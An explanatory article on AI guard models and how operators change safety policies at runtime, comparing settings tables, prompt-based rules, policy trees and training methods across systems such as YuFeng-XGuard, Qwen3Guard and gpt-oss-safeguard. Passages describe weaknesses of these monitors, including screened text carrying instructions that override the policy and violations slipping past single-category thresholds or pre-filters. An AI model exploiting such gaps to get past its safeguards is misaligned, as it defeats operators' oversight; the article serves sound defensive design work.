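# Changing LLM Safety Rules Without Retraining the Classifier

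## What a safety classifier detects and what a policy decides

A guard model is a classifier, usually a language model, that screens the text going into or coming out of another language model. Companies that offer chatbots, tutors or shopping assistants run one alongside the main model, which writes the answers. The guard model gives each text a label such as "safe" or "dangerous weapons", and usually attaches a number to that label. Ordinary software then lets the text through, blocks it, or takes a milder step, such as sending it to a human reviewer.

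The guard model can screen the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Screening the prompt uses less compute, since the main model never has to process a blocked prompt. But a harmless-looking prompt can lead to a harmful answer, and the main model may respond safely to an alarming one, so many operators screen both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes input and output checks as layers added to a main model that already has its own safety training.

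### How a definition of harm gets into the weights

Developers have traditionally trained these classifiers on labeled examples. Annotators apply a written policy to thousands of texts and mark each one safe or unsafe. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the annotators' labels. As OpenAI puts it, the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common.

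A classifier trained under one safety policy has that policy's definition of harm built in, and the definition cannot be edited directly. If the operator changes its rules on, for example, fictional violence, it has to relabel old examples or gather new ones, then retrain the model. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models for images, argues that training and testing under one fixed policy treats safety as a property of the image itself, when it actually depends on both the image and the rules being applied.

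There are still good reasons to build classifiers this way. They are fast and inexpensive to run, and their weakness shows only when the rules change. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model, which takes both the policy and the text as input.

An operator can try to change what a guard model flags by adding a runtime rule to its prompt. A runtime rule is text supplied with each request, so the model need not have learned it in training. This often fails with models trained on fixed labels. Such models tend to learn a shortcut from surface patterns to those labels, according to *SingGuard* (2026), a report on a guard model for text and images, and adding a policy to the prompt does not guarantee that the verdict will follow it. For example, a model trained on ten thousand texts about pistols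 marked unsafe may keep flagging pistols after an operator explains that it runs a shop for licensed hunters. A model's steerability is how reliably its verdicts change when the rule text changes.

### One question in three products

Suppose a user types, "Where can I buy prescription sleeping pills online?" The user is asking where to get a prescription medicine. They don't say whether they have a prescription, and they don't ask how to get the pills without one. A competent reader would describe the question in roughly this way wherever it appeared.

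The operator of a homework tutor for children will almost certainly want to block it and suggest talking to a parent. Rules for young users often differ from rules for adults. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-written policies for products with teenage users, including one on age-restricted goods and services. A single product can also have separate rules for each group. In OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a side-by-side comparison, the instructions for adults balance safety against helpfulness and autonomy, while teenagers get further protection against exposure to harmful topics.

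A pharmacy's assistant is meant to answer the same question, so blocking it there would be a malfunction. The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives a sound answer in its *BeSafeRx Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, which advises choosing a pharmacy that requires a prescription from a licensed professional, has a physical address in the United States, is licensed by the relevant state boards, and has a pharmacist available to answer questions.

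A general chatbot falls somewhere in between. Its operator might let the question through and screen the answer. The screen should allow an answer that repeats the FDA's checks and block one that recommends a website that ships sleeping pills to anyone who pays.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (Junyu Lin, Meizhen Liu et al., 2026), Alibaba's report on its guard model of the same name, includes two example runtime rules that reproduce the disagreement. The first narrows the category "Medicine" to text that encourages readers to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels, and has the model mark everything else on the subject as safe. The second, for an online marketplace, prohibits any request for medical goods, including pharmaceuticals. If the rules are read literally, the sleeping-pill question is safe under the first and violates the second.

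Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard paper draws on cases like these to separate "what the text implies", which it calls risk perception, from "what the product wants to block", which it calls policy. Risk perception is the guard model's judgment of which kind of risk a text carries, if any, and how serious that risk is. Policy enforcement is the decision about what to do, given that judgment and the operator's rules. The policy is the whole set of those rules, including the categories (named kinds of risk, such as medical advice or dangerous weapons), their definitions and exceptions, the cut-off scores, and the actions that follow. If risk perception and policy can be separated, an operator can rewrite the policy without changing the model's weights. YuFeng-XGuard attempts this by keeping a default policy in its weights and accepting additional rules at runtime.

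### An older idea from operating systems

The argument has a close precedent in operating systems research of the 1970s, though the Alibaba report does not cite it. Hydra was the kernel, or innermost layer, of an operating system for an experimental machine at Carnegie Mellon University. In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) blamed the rigidity of existing operating systems partly on their failure to separate mechanisms from policies. They credited Hansen with arguing for this separation earlier. They wanted the kernel to supply general tools and leave the complicated decisions to the people who built systems on top of it.

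"Protection is a mechanism; security is a policy," Wulf and colleagues wrote of access rights in Hydra. A program could use a file or other object only if it held a "capability", an unforgeable reference that listed what the holder could do with that object. The kernel checked capabilities, but others decided who should get one and whether to ask for a password first.

A year later Levin, Cohen and colleagues (1975), in *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA*, examined how outside programs could set policy for three of the kernel's mechanisms (scheduling, paging and protection). They described the kernel as composed "(almost) entirely" of mechanisms. The "almost" was needed because the kernel still made a few policy decisions. Something had to arbitrate when two programs needed the same physical resource, so Levin and colleagues kept just enough policy in the kernel to guarantee fairness.

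The comparison with guard models is useful, but it makes them seem more exact than they are. A capability check determines exactly whether a program holds a right. Deciding whether a paragraph "encourages" the purchase of drugs requires judgement, which a guard model learns from people's judgements.

### Why rules change after release

This matters mainly because policies change. If they didn't, an operator could train a classifier once and be done. A company that sells a chatbot to adults, for example, may launch a version for schools that needs stricter rules. Policies also differ between markets and communities. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the social network X permits consensual adult content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content. The paper describes this as a difference in strictness, meaning how mild a risk must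 be before the operator allows it, and notes that a platform's strictness also drifts over time.

The right policy also depends on local law. *YuFeng-XGuard* warns that its default categories may not fit every region's laws and culture. One of its sample rules limits the terrorism category to text glorifying the leaders of groups that the United Nations or the Chinese government recognises as terrorist. An operator outside China would substitute its own authorities. Similarly, the FDA's checks for online pharmacies are specific to the United States, so the pharmacy assistant would need different ones abroad.

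An operator can also loosen its rules over time. OpenAI often starts a new model under stricter policies, then adjusts them once it better understands how the risks appear in real use. Its internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, takes written rules as input, which lets the company update them faster than it could by retraining.

Some dangers are ones that nobody foresaw when the training data was assembled. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies did not describe how these safeguards work. The safeguards could be guard models, further training of the main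 models, limits on access, or some mixture.

If another operator wanted a guard model to cover new cryptographic attacks, it would need a new rule. The default "Hacker Attack" category in YuFeng-XGuard lists denial-of-service attacks, SQL injection (slipping commands into a website's database) and phishing as its examples, and a page of number theory resembles none of them. The rule would also have to leave room for students and for working cryptographers, who test systems by trying to break them, a practice that Anthropic and OpenAI call best practice. An operator could draft such a rule quickly, but the guard model might not recognise a new attack from its mathematics, and editing the rule would not give the model knowledge it lacks.

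### Counting the mistakes

Comparing guard models, or checking one after a rule change, requires a few metrics. In an example set of 1,000 prompts to the general chatbot, 100 break its operator's rules. The guard model flags 80 prompts, and 60 of those are real violations.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of violations that the model flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Low precision means annoyed users, and low recall means harm getting through. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

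$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier needs both to be high to get a high F1. Flagging all 1,000 prompts would give perfect recall but a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of only 0.18.

Most guard models can also supply a confidence score, the probability that the model gives to its own label. (A severity score instead grades how harmful the text is.) The operator's software acts when the confidence score is at or above a set threshold. In one of the Alibaba team's demonstrations, a user asks for marketing copy for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels, and the model assigns the request to a newly added category of restricted goods with a confidence of 0.67. The software would block the request at a threshold of 0.5, which the team used for prompts in its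 experiments, but would allow it at 0.7. Raising a threshold generally increases precision and reduces recall.

An operator can read a threshold as a probability only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of 200 texts scored at about 0.8, around 160 should be violations. If only 110 are, the model is overconfident, and an operator who set the threshold at 0.8 expecting few false alarms will get many.

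All of these measures depend on a policy that defines which texts count as violations. In the 1,000-prompt example, the operator might relax its rules so that only 40 of the original 100 violations still count. If the model's 80 flags include 36 of those 40, precision falls to 0.45, recall rises to 0.90 and F1 falls to 0.60, even though the model and the prompts are unchanged.

Published benchmarks show the same effect. Qwen3Guard, another guard model, has a strict mode and a loose one, and *YuFeng-XGuard* reports results for both. On prompts from a moderation dataset that OpenAI released, the 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 81.1% in loose mode and 68.1% in strict mode. On S-Eval, a different safety benchmark, strict mode scored higher, with 86.6% against 72.7% in loose mode. Which mode detects harm better depends on whose labels one trusts.

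The Alibaba team met this problem in its own training data, which it pooled from many public sources. When it relabelled everything under a single scheme, some texts flipped between safe and unsafe because each source had its own implicit standard. The team filtered out a portion of these, about 10% of the data, to give the model a more consistent target. That is sensible engineering, but it teaches a chosen standard to the part of the system that is supposed only to detect. The default categories also contain judgements. "Social Ethics" covers content that violates "widely accepted societal moral standards", and "Dangerous Weapons" refers to illegal weapons, which presupposes some country's law. Describing the sleeping-pill question as a request for a place to buy a prescription medicine seems to require much less judgement. But guard models mostly learn from verdicts rather than descriptions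 like this, and the people who reached those verdicts, or built the models that did, had some idea of what ought to be blocked. It is therefore unclear whether detection can be free of policy at all.

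## Choosing where the rules are kept

A guard model's weights may always contain some policy, but an operator can choose how much to keep there and how much to keep somewhere easier to edit. The editable rules can go in ordinary software that acts on the model's labels and scores, in the text the model reads with each request, or in a structure, such as a tree, that splits one large decision into several small ones. Each arrangement makes some rule changes quick while others still require retraining, so operators should work out which changes they expect before they pick a model.

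### A settings table outside the model

In the simplest design, the guard model has a fixed list of categories and returns one of them for each text, along with a confidence score. The operator's software then looks up that category in a table of switches, thresholds and actions. For the three products that received the sleeping-pill question, part of the table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

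| Category | Homework tutor | Pharmacy assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Block at 0.3 | Off | Human review at 0.6 |
| Dangerous weapons | Block at 0.3 | Block at 0.5 | Block at 0.7 |

An edit to the table takes effect on the next request and adds no model time. If an operator raises a threshold, the software can only block fewer texts, because the scores stay the same. If the operator instead rewrites a rule that the model reads, there is no guarantee that the change will go in the intended direction.

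*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a platform where each request can carry these settings in a short configuration that lists the categories to detect and sets a threshold. The same server can then screen for data leaks and fraudulent advice for a bank and handle the next request for a creative-writing site that has turned off political filtering. The guard model's first output token (a word or piece of a word) is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the platform compares the probability of "unsafe" with the threshold. Wang and Li report that 95% of requests finish within 274.6 milliseconds.

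Wang and Li describe high sensitivity as acting on less certain signals, yet the threshold they label "high" is 0.7, the least sensitive of the platform's three presets. The category switches are also less separate from the model than the threshold is. The model's verdict is a single safe-or-unsafe token, so a switch has to work through the prompt, and the platform adjusts its prompt template to match the active categories. Turning off political content could therefore shift the model's verdicts on hate speech too.

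Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a coarser control. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. According to Qwen, users can reclassify these texts on demand without changing the model. In Mozilla.ai's software wrapper, documented on its *Qwen3Guard* page, one flag in the calling code sets the mode. The wrapper also rejects a text if it cannot find a verdict in the model's output, which is a sensible default for any guard model that generates its verdict as text.

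The meaning of the switch depends on how the Qwen team drew the middle band. The team had noticed that the mix of safe and unsafe training examples changes how tolerant a model becomes, so it split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with a mix that made it lean towards "unsafe" and one with a mix that made it lean towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team labelled a text "controversial" if the two models disagreed. The band therefore marks texts near the boundary of one team's labels, and nobody checked whether a school and a pharmacy would disagree about them.

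The switch is still useful because neither mode does best on every benchmark. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version across seven English prompt benchmarks, using the better mode's score on each. Either mode alone averages about 86%, so an operator who knows in advance which mode to use would gain roughly four points.

Qwen3Guard's two modes accept or reject the controversial band as a whole, as Wang and Li object, but the model also names a category, so an operator's software could block controversial texts about self-harm while allowing controversial political ones. Their stronger objection is that Qwen3Guard writes its verdict as a line of text whose first token carries no useful probability, so the operator has only three levels to choose from, whereas OpenGuardrails offers a continuous scale.

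Neither system lets an operator redefine a category through its settings. In the table above, the pharmacy switched Medicine off so that it could answer its customers, but this also turned off screening for answers that recommend a website shipping pills to anyone who pays. The pharmacy needs a narrower category, which it can't create with switches and thresholds.

### Rules in the prompt

The pharmacy could write the narrower category in plain language and give it to a model that takes written rules as input. The pharmacy's policy might prohibit text that recommends sellers who don't ask for a prescription, and explicitly allow general questions about where to buy medicines.

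With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator puts the policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the operator's instructions, and the text to check in the user message, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The model reasons through the policy in a separate channel, then gives its verdict in the format the policy requests, such as a bare 0 or 1, or a record that cites the relevant rule and adds a short rationale. The operator can also set how much the model reasons. The operator's own software then blocks, escalates or ignores the result.

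This design allows far more kinds of change than a settings table. An operator can redefine a category, add an exception or replace the whole list. OpenAI recommends it for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and for risks with too few examples to train on. It also says the design suits cases where label quality matters more than speed.

More rules do not always help, however. OpenAI found in early testing that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. Adding further policies to the same prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests this by giving the model several policies at once and scoring a point only if it labels the text correctly under all of them. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3%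 of texts, the 20-billion-parameter version on 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner on 52.2%.

Those figures understate how accurately a model judges each policy. If a model judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right on 48% of texts. The report doesn't give the number of policies in the test, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. Still, an operator who needs every label correct, such as to route cases to different teams, should expect frequent mistakes when bundling rules.

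The larger model also seems to offer little benefit for its extra compute when there is only one policy to apply. Both versions had an F1 of 82.9% on the moderation dataset OpenAI released in 2022, and the smaller one scored slightly higher on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user queries to a chatbot, at 79.9% to 79.3%.

When the rules and the screened text share one input, a writer can try to override the rules from within the text. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the model print a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The 120-billion-parameter version resisted in 72.8% of cases and the 20-billion-parameter version in 51.2%, both lower rates than those of the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from. The models acted as chatbots in these tests, a use that OpenAI advises against, so the results may not apply to classification. But people who want to get past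 a filter will write instructions to it, and an operator should include such texts in its own tests. These instructions can't change a threshold set in ordinary software, though they may still affect the score that the software compares with it.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) handles policies that are too long to send in full by cutting the operator's documents into overlapping passages and storing them in a searchable index. For each answer under review, it retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the answer. One instance of a language model then argues that the answer violates the policy, and another defends the answer. After two rounds, a judge scores the answer from 1 to 3 for conflict with the policy and from 1 to 3 for potential to cause practical harm. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

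The operator changes the rules by replacing the documents. Suleymanov and colleagues replaced them with a policy on Wikipedia vandalism and, without any training, reached 90% accuracy on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. On the paper's main safety benchmarks, the best version of CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy, against 86% for WildGuard, a fixed classifier from 2024. The debate therefore helps more with flexibility and citations than with accuracy, and each verdict requires five generated texts (two from each side and one from the judge).

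CourtGuard's scoring formula also sets policy, independently of the documents. An answer that plainly breaks a rule but could do little practical harm gets 3 plus 1, which counts as only borderline. If the homework tutor's rules banned all talk of online dating, for example, CourtGuard might rate even the clearest violations as borderline. To prevent this, the operator would have to change the formula as well as the documents.

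### A tree of smaller decisions

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to keep prompts short. Its guard model screens the actions of AI agents, such as sending email or reading files on a user's behalf. The model uses a tree of policies with 85 nodes, 73 of them leaves. Sixty-one leaves each cover one law or company policy, ten cover cybersecurity tasks, one covers privacy, and one covers general content moderation.

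At each branching point, the model reads short descriptions of the branches and picks a branch. When it reaches a leaf, it reads only that leaf's rules and labels, then judges the action. The person or program calling Jev-Guard must state which kind of audit it wants and, where relevant, which law applies. Each request reaches only one leaf, so an action that needs both a privacy check and a security check takes two requests.

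The judgment comes from two "heads", small final layers that turn the model's internal state into an answer. The safety head outputs safe or unsafe. The choice head picks from the leaf's labels, such as "compliant" and "violation", by comparing its representation of the case with the wording of each label. An operator can therefore add a label without adding anything to the model, but rewording a label can change the answer even when the label's meaning stays the same.

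Hu and colleagues kept the weights fixed and edited the rules. In one edit, they cut the limit on data retention from 90 days to 30, which turned six previously compliant actions into violations. The safety head classified all six correctly, while the choice head still classified them as compliant. But the safety head also marked six cases of 14-day retention as unsafe, although both limits allow them. An operator's software would have missed all six new violations if it used the choice head, or blocked permitted storage if it used the safety head.

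Checking a retention period against a limit in days is arithmetic, so it is a poor use of a language model's judgement. An operator could have the model extract the period and let ordinary code compare it with the 30-day limit. The model might still misread the period, but changing the limit would then be as predictable as changing a threshold.

Moving a leaf or reordering branches in the tree left all 200 test routing decisions unchanged, but inserting a new level reduced routing accuracy from 95% to 86%, with all the new errors in cybersecurity. The model handled changes to labels less reliably. It got all 24 test actions right after Hu and colleagues added a label, but only 12 after they deleted one and named a fallback. When they split a label in two, it failed on all four actions that needed the finer distinction. These tests are small, but they suggest that an operator can move branches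 or add a label fairly safely, and should recheck the model's decisions after adding a level or after deleting or splitting a label.

Jev-Guard also has a separate permission step that decides whether to allow an action, ask a person or block it, and this step uses neither the leaf's rules nor the diagnosis. Hu and colleagues had a good reason for this, as an agent may need to save a phishing email for an authorised investigation. But an operator who tightens a leaf's retention rule changes only the warnings. The agent can keep the data until someone also changes the default policy or the explicit limits that the permission step uses.

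The tree's benefit is uncertain. Hu and colleagues compared it with a single prompt containing all 73 policies. The tree took 205 milliseconds on average, against 725 for the full prompt. With the full prompt, the model used labels from outside the correct leaf in 115 of 128 cases, compared with 12 for the tree. But the full prompt was more accurate at separating safe from unsafe cases, at 79% against 66%. It missed 11 of 50 unsafe cases, while the tree missed 27 and failed to reach a leaf on one more. The gap is imprecise with so few cases, but an operator can't assume that showing the model less text will improve its verdicts.

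The branching itself added little. When Hu and colleagues let the model choose among all 73 leaf descriptions in one step, it found the right leaf 92.4% of the time, compared with 93.1% with branching, and it was faster. The stronger argument for a tree is that people can find and edit one rule without disturbing the rest, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether this makes maintenance easier.

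### YuFeng-XGuard's hybrid design

Many operators want to change two or three rules and keep sensible defaults for everything else. Alibaba designed the 8-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard for this situation. Its prompt combines a fixed list of categories with an optional block of runtime rules. Shortened and paraphrased, the template in *YuFeng-XGuard* looks like this:

```
TASK
Choose the one category that best fits the input.

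CATEGORY LIST
sec   Safe
dw    Dangerous Weapons
med   Medicine
...   (26 more codes)

RUNTIME RULES (optional)
med: Medicine
  - [the operator's new definition]
a: [name of a new category]
  - [the operator's definition]

OUTPUT
First the category code, then a short explanation.

INPUT
[text to check]
```

The list has 28 kinds of risk plus "safe". To redefine a built-in category, the operator repeats its code and name and writes a new definition underneath. To add a category, the operator gives it a name and a single-letter code. The code is a single letter because it has to fit in one token, which limits the number of additions to roughly the size of the alphabet.

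The model's first output token is the category code. The software can stop there and use the token's probability as the confidence score, which it compares with that category's threshold in a settings table. An operator can lower the threshold for weapons in the table and rewrite the definition of medicine in the prompt without changing the weights.

If the operator wants a reason for an audit or a human reviewer, the model writes an explanation after the label. This order keeps routine decisions fast, but it means the explanation cannot have influenced the label. The explanation is therefore a justification of the label and may not reveal why the model chose it.

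The Alibaba team also tested having the model explain before labeling. For a model trained only on worked examples, explaining first usually made the labels slightly worse. After further training by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels, explaining first scored higher on six of eight test sets. On multilingual prompts, the extra training raised the explain-first F1 from 74.2% to 79.3%. But it did little for the faster label-first order, so the team left it out of the final model.

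Choosing a single category can let a violation through when a text involves more than one. Suppose the model gives a request for black-market opioids a probability of 0.48 for Medicine and 0.45 for Drug Crimes. The published decision rule checks only the top category. If the operator has set a threshold of 0.5 for Medicine, the request passes, even though the two violation categories have a combined probability of 0.93. An operator can avoid this by having its software examine the probabilities of all the categories, which the model already produces.

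The template also shows that detection is only partly separate from policy. It lists "Medicine" by name without defining it. According to *YuFeng-XGuard*, the model learned the standards for its built-in categories in training and does not receive them in the prompt. The paper publishes a one-sentence description of each category for human readers. Editing that description would not change how the model classifies content, and the standard the model applies may differ from the description.

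An operator who doesn't redefine a category is using a rule that nobody can read in full. If the operator writes a definition, the model has to follow a few lines of text instead of the standard it learned from millions of examples. Alibaba trained the model on synthetic rules to do this, but changing an existing category still appears to be harder than adding a new one. The model's F1 was 91% on a test of added rules and 75% on a test of widened and narrowed rules, though the two tests used different texts.

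The smaller version of YuFeng-XGuard, with 0.6 billion parameters, lacks this ability. Alibaba trained it to imitate the 8-billion version but left out the data on runtime rules, and the template's optional block is only for the larger model. The difference doesn't show up on ordinary benchmarks, which judge prompts by fixed standards. On these, the small model's average F1 is 82.5% and the large model's is 82.8%. An operator who chose the small model based on those scores would have no reason to expect it to follow a pasted-in new definition of Medicine, but could still adjust thresholds and ignore unwanted categories.

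In SingGuard, from Ant Group, an operator's policy replaces the built-in categories entirely, and the model judges only against the new rules, according to its model card. This makes the active policy easier to inspect, because the operator's text contains all of it. But if a shop submits a policy that covers only counterfeit goods, SingGuard will no longer screen for self-harm or weapons. YuFeng-XGuard keeps categories active when the operator doesn't mention them. Forgetting a rule therefore tends to cause missed harm in SingGuard and unwanted blocking in YuFeng-XGuard.

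### What each request costs

A guard model usually writes its output more slowly than it reads its input, because it produces output one token at a time. Hu and colleagues trained a version of their 2-billion-parameter model to generate its answer as text, and it took a median of 514 milliseconds per case. Jev-Guard, which reads the answer directly from its heads, took 58 milliseconds and was about as accurate. A full Jev-Guard review, with routing and the permission step, averaged 240 milliseconds.

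Reasoning models are slower still, since they can emit hundreds of intermediate tokens for one decision, according to ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools. To limit the compute its own Safety Reasoner uses, OpenAI has smaller, faster classifiers select the content it assesses. In some cases OpenAI also runs the model in parallel with the product so that the user does not have to wait, and intervenes if the model detects something unsafe, though the user may already have seen part of the answer.

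In pre-filtering, a small classifier uses what it learned in training to select which messages reach the model that can read the rules. If an operator adds a rule about a new kind of fraud and the classifier labels such messages harmless, they will never reach that model. Operators therefore need to check the filter as well when they change the rules.

Reading a token takes less compute than generating one, but the policy can be much longer than the message being checked. With a 500-token policy and 50-token messages, a model checking a million messages would process 50 million tokens of messages and 500 million tokens of the same rules.

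Most of that repetition is avoidable. These models process text from left to right, so their work on the policy does not depend on the message that follows. A server can store that work and reuse it if the policy comes first and stays exactly the same. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for a small guard model that answers with a single 0 or 1, puts the policy first in its prompt, as does YuFeng-XGuard's template. When a rule changes, the server must process the new policy once, which is trivial. The saving shrinks if every customer has different rules, because the server must then store separate work for each.

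To check a message against many rules, an operator can call the model separately for each rule, but the cost grows with the number of rules. Putting all the questions into one prompt avoids the extra calls but risks having the answers affect each other. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), a vendor announcement from October, calls this effect contamination. For example, a message that clearly violates a harassment rule might become more likely to get a "yes" for threats. OpenAI's finding that extra policies reduce accuracy is consistent with this, although it doesn't establish the cause.

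Zentropi says it trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent and built server software that reuses stored work for a fixed policy. The model answers all the questions in a single pass and generates no output tokens. The company says adding policies barely affects the time taken "when controlling for prompt length". More policies normally mean a longer prompt, though reusing stored work offsets much of the added time. Zentropi still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions individually before taking a sensitive action, so the answers presumably still affect one another to some extent.

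### Matching the design to the change

*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) proposes choosing a model by its accuracy on the operator's own policy, its cost at the operator's scale, its speed, and how easily the operator can steer it as the policy changes. The guide, from ROOST and the company Musubi, also covers when to pass cases from a small model to a larger one and when a single model is better.

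Speed now rules out fewer designs. Live chat long relied on fixed classifiers because generative models took seconds per check. Musubi's PolicyLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, reads a written policy and scores several categories in one pass, which Ponak and colleagues say is fast enough for live chat. The rule changes an operator expects are therefore a better basis than speed for choosing a design, and many operators will need more than one design.

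| Expected change | Suitable design | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch categories on or off, or adjust thresholds for each customer | Settings table, as in OpenGuardrails | Cannot redefine a category |
| Move a whole product between cautious and permissive | Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes | Training fixed which texts count as controversial |
| Redefine a few categories, or add some, and keep the other defaults | YuFeng-XGuard, 8-billion version | Built-in standards are unwritten and may persist |
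| Replace the whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard or SingGuard | Anything left out of the new policy goes unscreened |
| Apply many written rules to heavy traffic | CoPE-B-S1 or PolicyLM | Verdicts may affect one another |
| Update long policy documents | CourtGuard | Several generated texts per verdict, and a fixed scoring formula |
| Edit one of many specialised rules | Policy tree, as in Jev-Guard | Routing errors, and edits that only one output follows |
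| Change a number, such as a time limit | Model extracts the number, ordinary code compares it | Model may misread the number |
| Catch a danger that the model does not recognise | New training or a more capable model | Slow, and needs examples |

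## Training a model to follow rules it has not seen

A guard model that takes rules in its prompt has to learn to use them, and ordinary training on labeled examples does not teach this. Suppose every training prompt contains the same policy. The policy then can't help the model tell safe examples from unsafe ones, so the model can reduce its errors only by using the text under review, and it learns the shortcut from surface patterns to labels. If an operator later replaces the policy, the model's labels may not change, because it never needed the policy to predict them.

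### What training on one policy costs

*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models with their corresponding general-purpose chat models. Each model received the relevant policy in its prompt. One test had 2,333 examples from financial services, with categories that general safety policies lack, such as financial misconduct and disclosure of confidential information.

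The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.65 on this test, and the matching chat model had 0.81. The guard model missed 45% of the violations, compared with 17% for the chat model. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version also scored lower than its chat model (0.70 versus 0.80), as did Granite Guardian, by a smaller margin (0.83 versus 0.86). The smallest guard model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, scored slightly higher than its matching chat model.

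Commercial guard models differ from chat models in many ways, so Liu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model on Aegis 2.0, a general safety dataset, with one fixed policy. Its F1 for naming the violated category rose from 0.17 to 0.80 on Aegis but fell from 0.19 to 0.02 on the finance test. Its finance score on the simpler task of labeling text safe or unsafe rose from 0.54 to 0.71. The training seems to have improved the model's general ability to detect unsafe text, including in finance, while nearly eliminating its ability to match a text to an unfamiliar rule.

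### One text, opposite labels

Developers usually address this problem by training the model on the same text under different rules, some of which make it a violation and some of which don't, so the correct label depends on the policy. The table below gives an example using the sleeping-pill question, "Where can I buy prescription sleeping pills online?" The starting rule paraphrases YuFeng-XGuard's published description of Medicine. The edits are invented, and each builds on the one before.

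| Edit | Rule change | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Medicine covers giving a diagnosis, treatment plan or prescription without professional qualifications | Safe |
| 1. Add a category | Counterfeit Goods covers requests for fake branded products | Safe |
| 2. Widen | Medicine also covers requests to buy prescription drugs | Medicine |
| 3. Narrow | Medicine does not cover remedies sold without a prescription | Medicine |
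| 4. Narrow again | Medicine does not cover questions about where to buy a drug, unless the user wants to avoid needing a prescription | Safe |

A model that always links buying pills online with Medicine gets three of the five rows wrong, and a model that always answers "safe" gets two wrong. Only a model that uses the rules can get them all right. Edits 1 and 3 matter because they don't change the label. If every edit reversed the label, the model could learn to reverse its verdict whenever a rule was unusual, regardless of what it meant.

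In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method contradictory example training. They used it to train CoPE-A-9B, an earlier 9-billion-parameter model from Zentropi. The training data covered seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each subject, the team wrote a moderately strict policy and four differently worded variations, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they then made three to five small changes to each of the five policies, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. This gave roughly 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects, with the same texts labeled separately under each policy.

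The small changes force the model to read closely, because two prompts can be almost identical and still have opposite labels. They also require clear policies, though whether a policy was wise made no difference to the training. If a policy is vague, the model can do well by guessing what people generally find offensive, so Chakrabarti and colleagues kept only policies that produced consistent labels, with an agreement score of at least 0.9.

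Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy variations held out of training. Its F1 on hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. On harassment, CoPE's F1 was lower, at 73%, but GPT-4o's was only 30%. The held-out policies covered the same seven subjects as the training policies, so these results are mainly evidence that CoPE can handle a new position on a familiar subject. Rules on a new subject, such as unlicensed investment advice, would require it to generalize further.

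### Generating rule changes automatically

Writing and checking policies by hand takes time, and a model needs a great many examples. Alibaba's team automated the work for YuFeng-XGuard in three stages, which *YuFeng-XGuard* describes:

1. **Invent the rules.** A general-purpose language model, such as Qwen3-32B, receives a text and its original label. It writes one or more rules that add a category, widen one or narrow one. Its instructions specify whether the new rules should keep the original label or reverse it.
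2. **Judge the text again.** The model receives only the text and the new rules, then writes a fresh verdict and explanation.
3. **Filter the results.** A second language model checks whether the verdict follows from the rules, and the team discards examples on which the two models disagree.

The second stage judges the text from the rule alone, which guards against wrong verdicts when the model has written the wrong rule. Suppose the first stage calls for a rule that bans a text about making fireworks at home, but the model writes one that bans only selling them. If the model wrote the verdict along with the rule, it might invent a reason why the text is still banned. The second stage instead finds the text safe, so the pair is a correct training example, though not the intended one.

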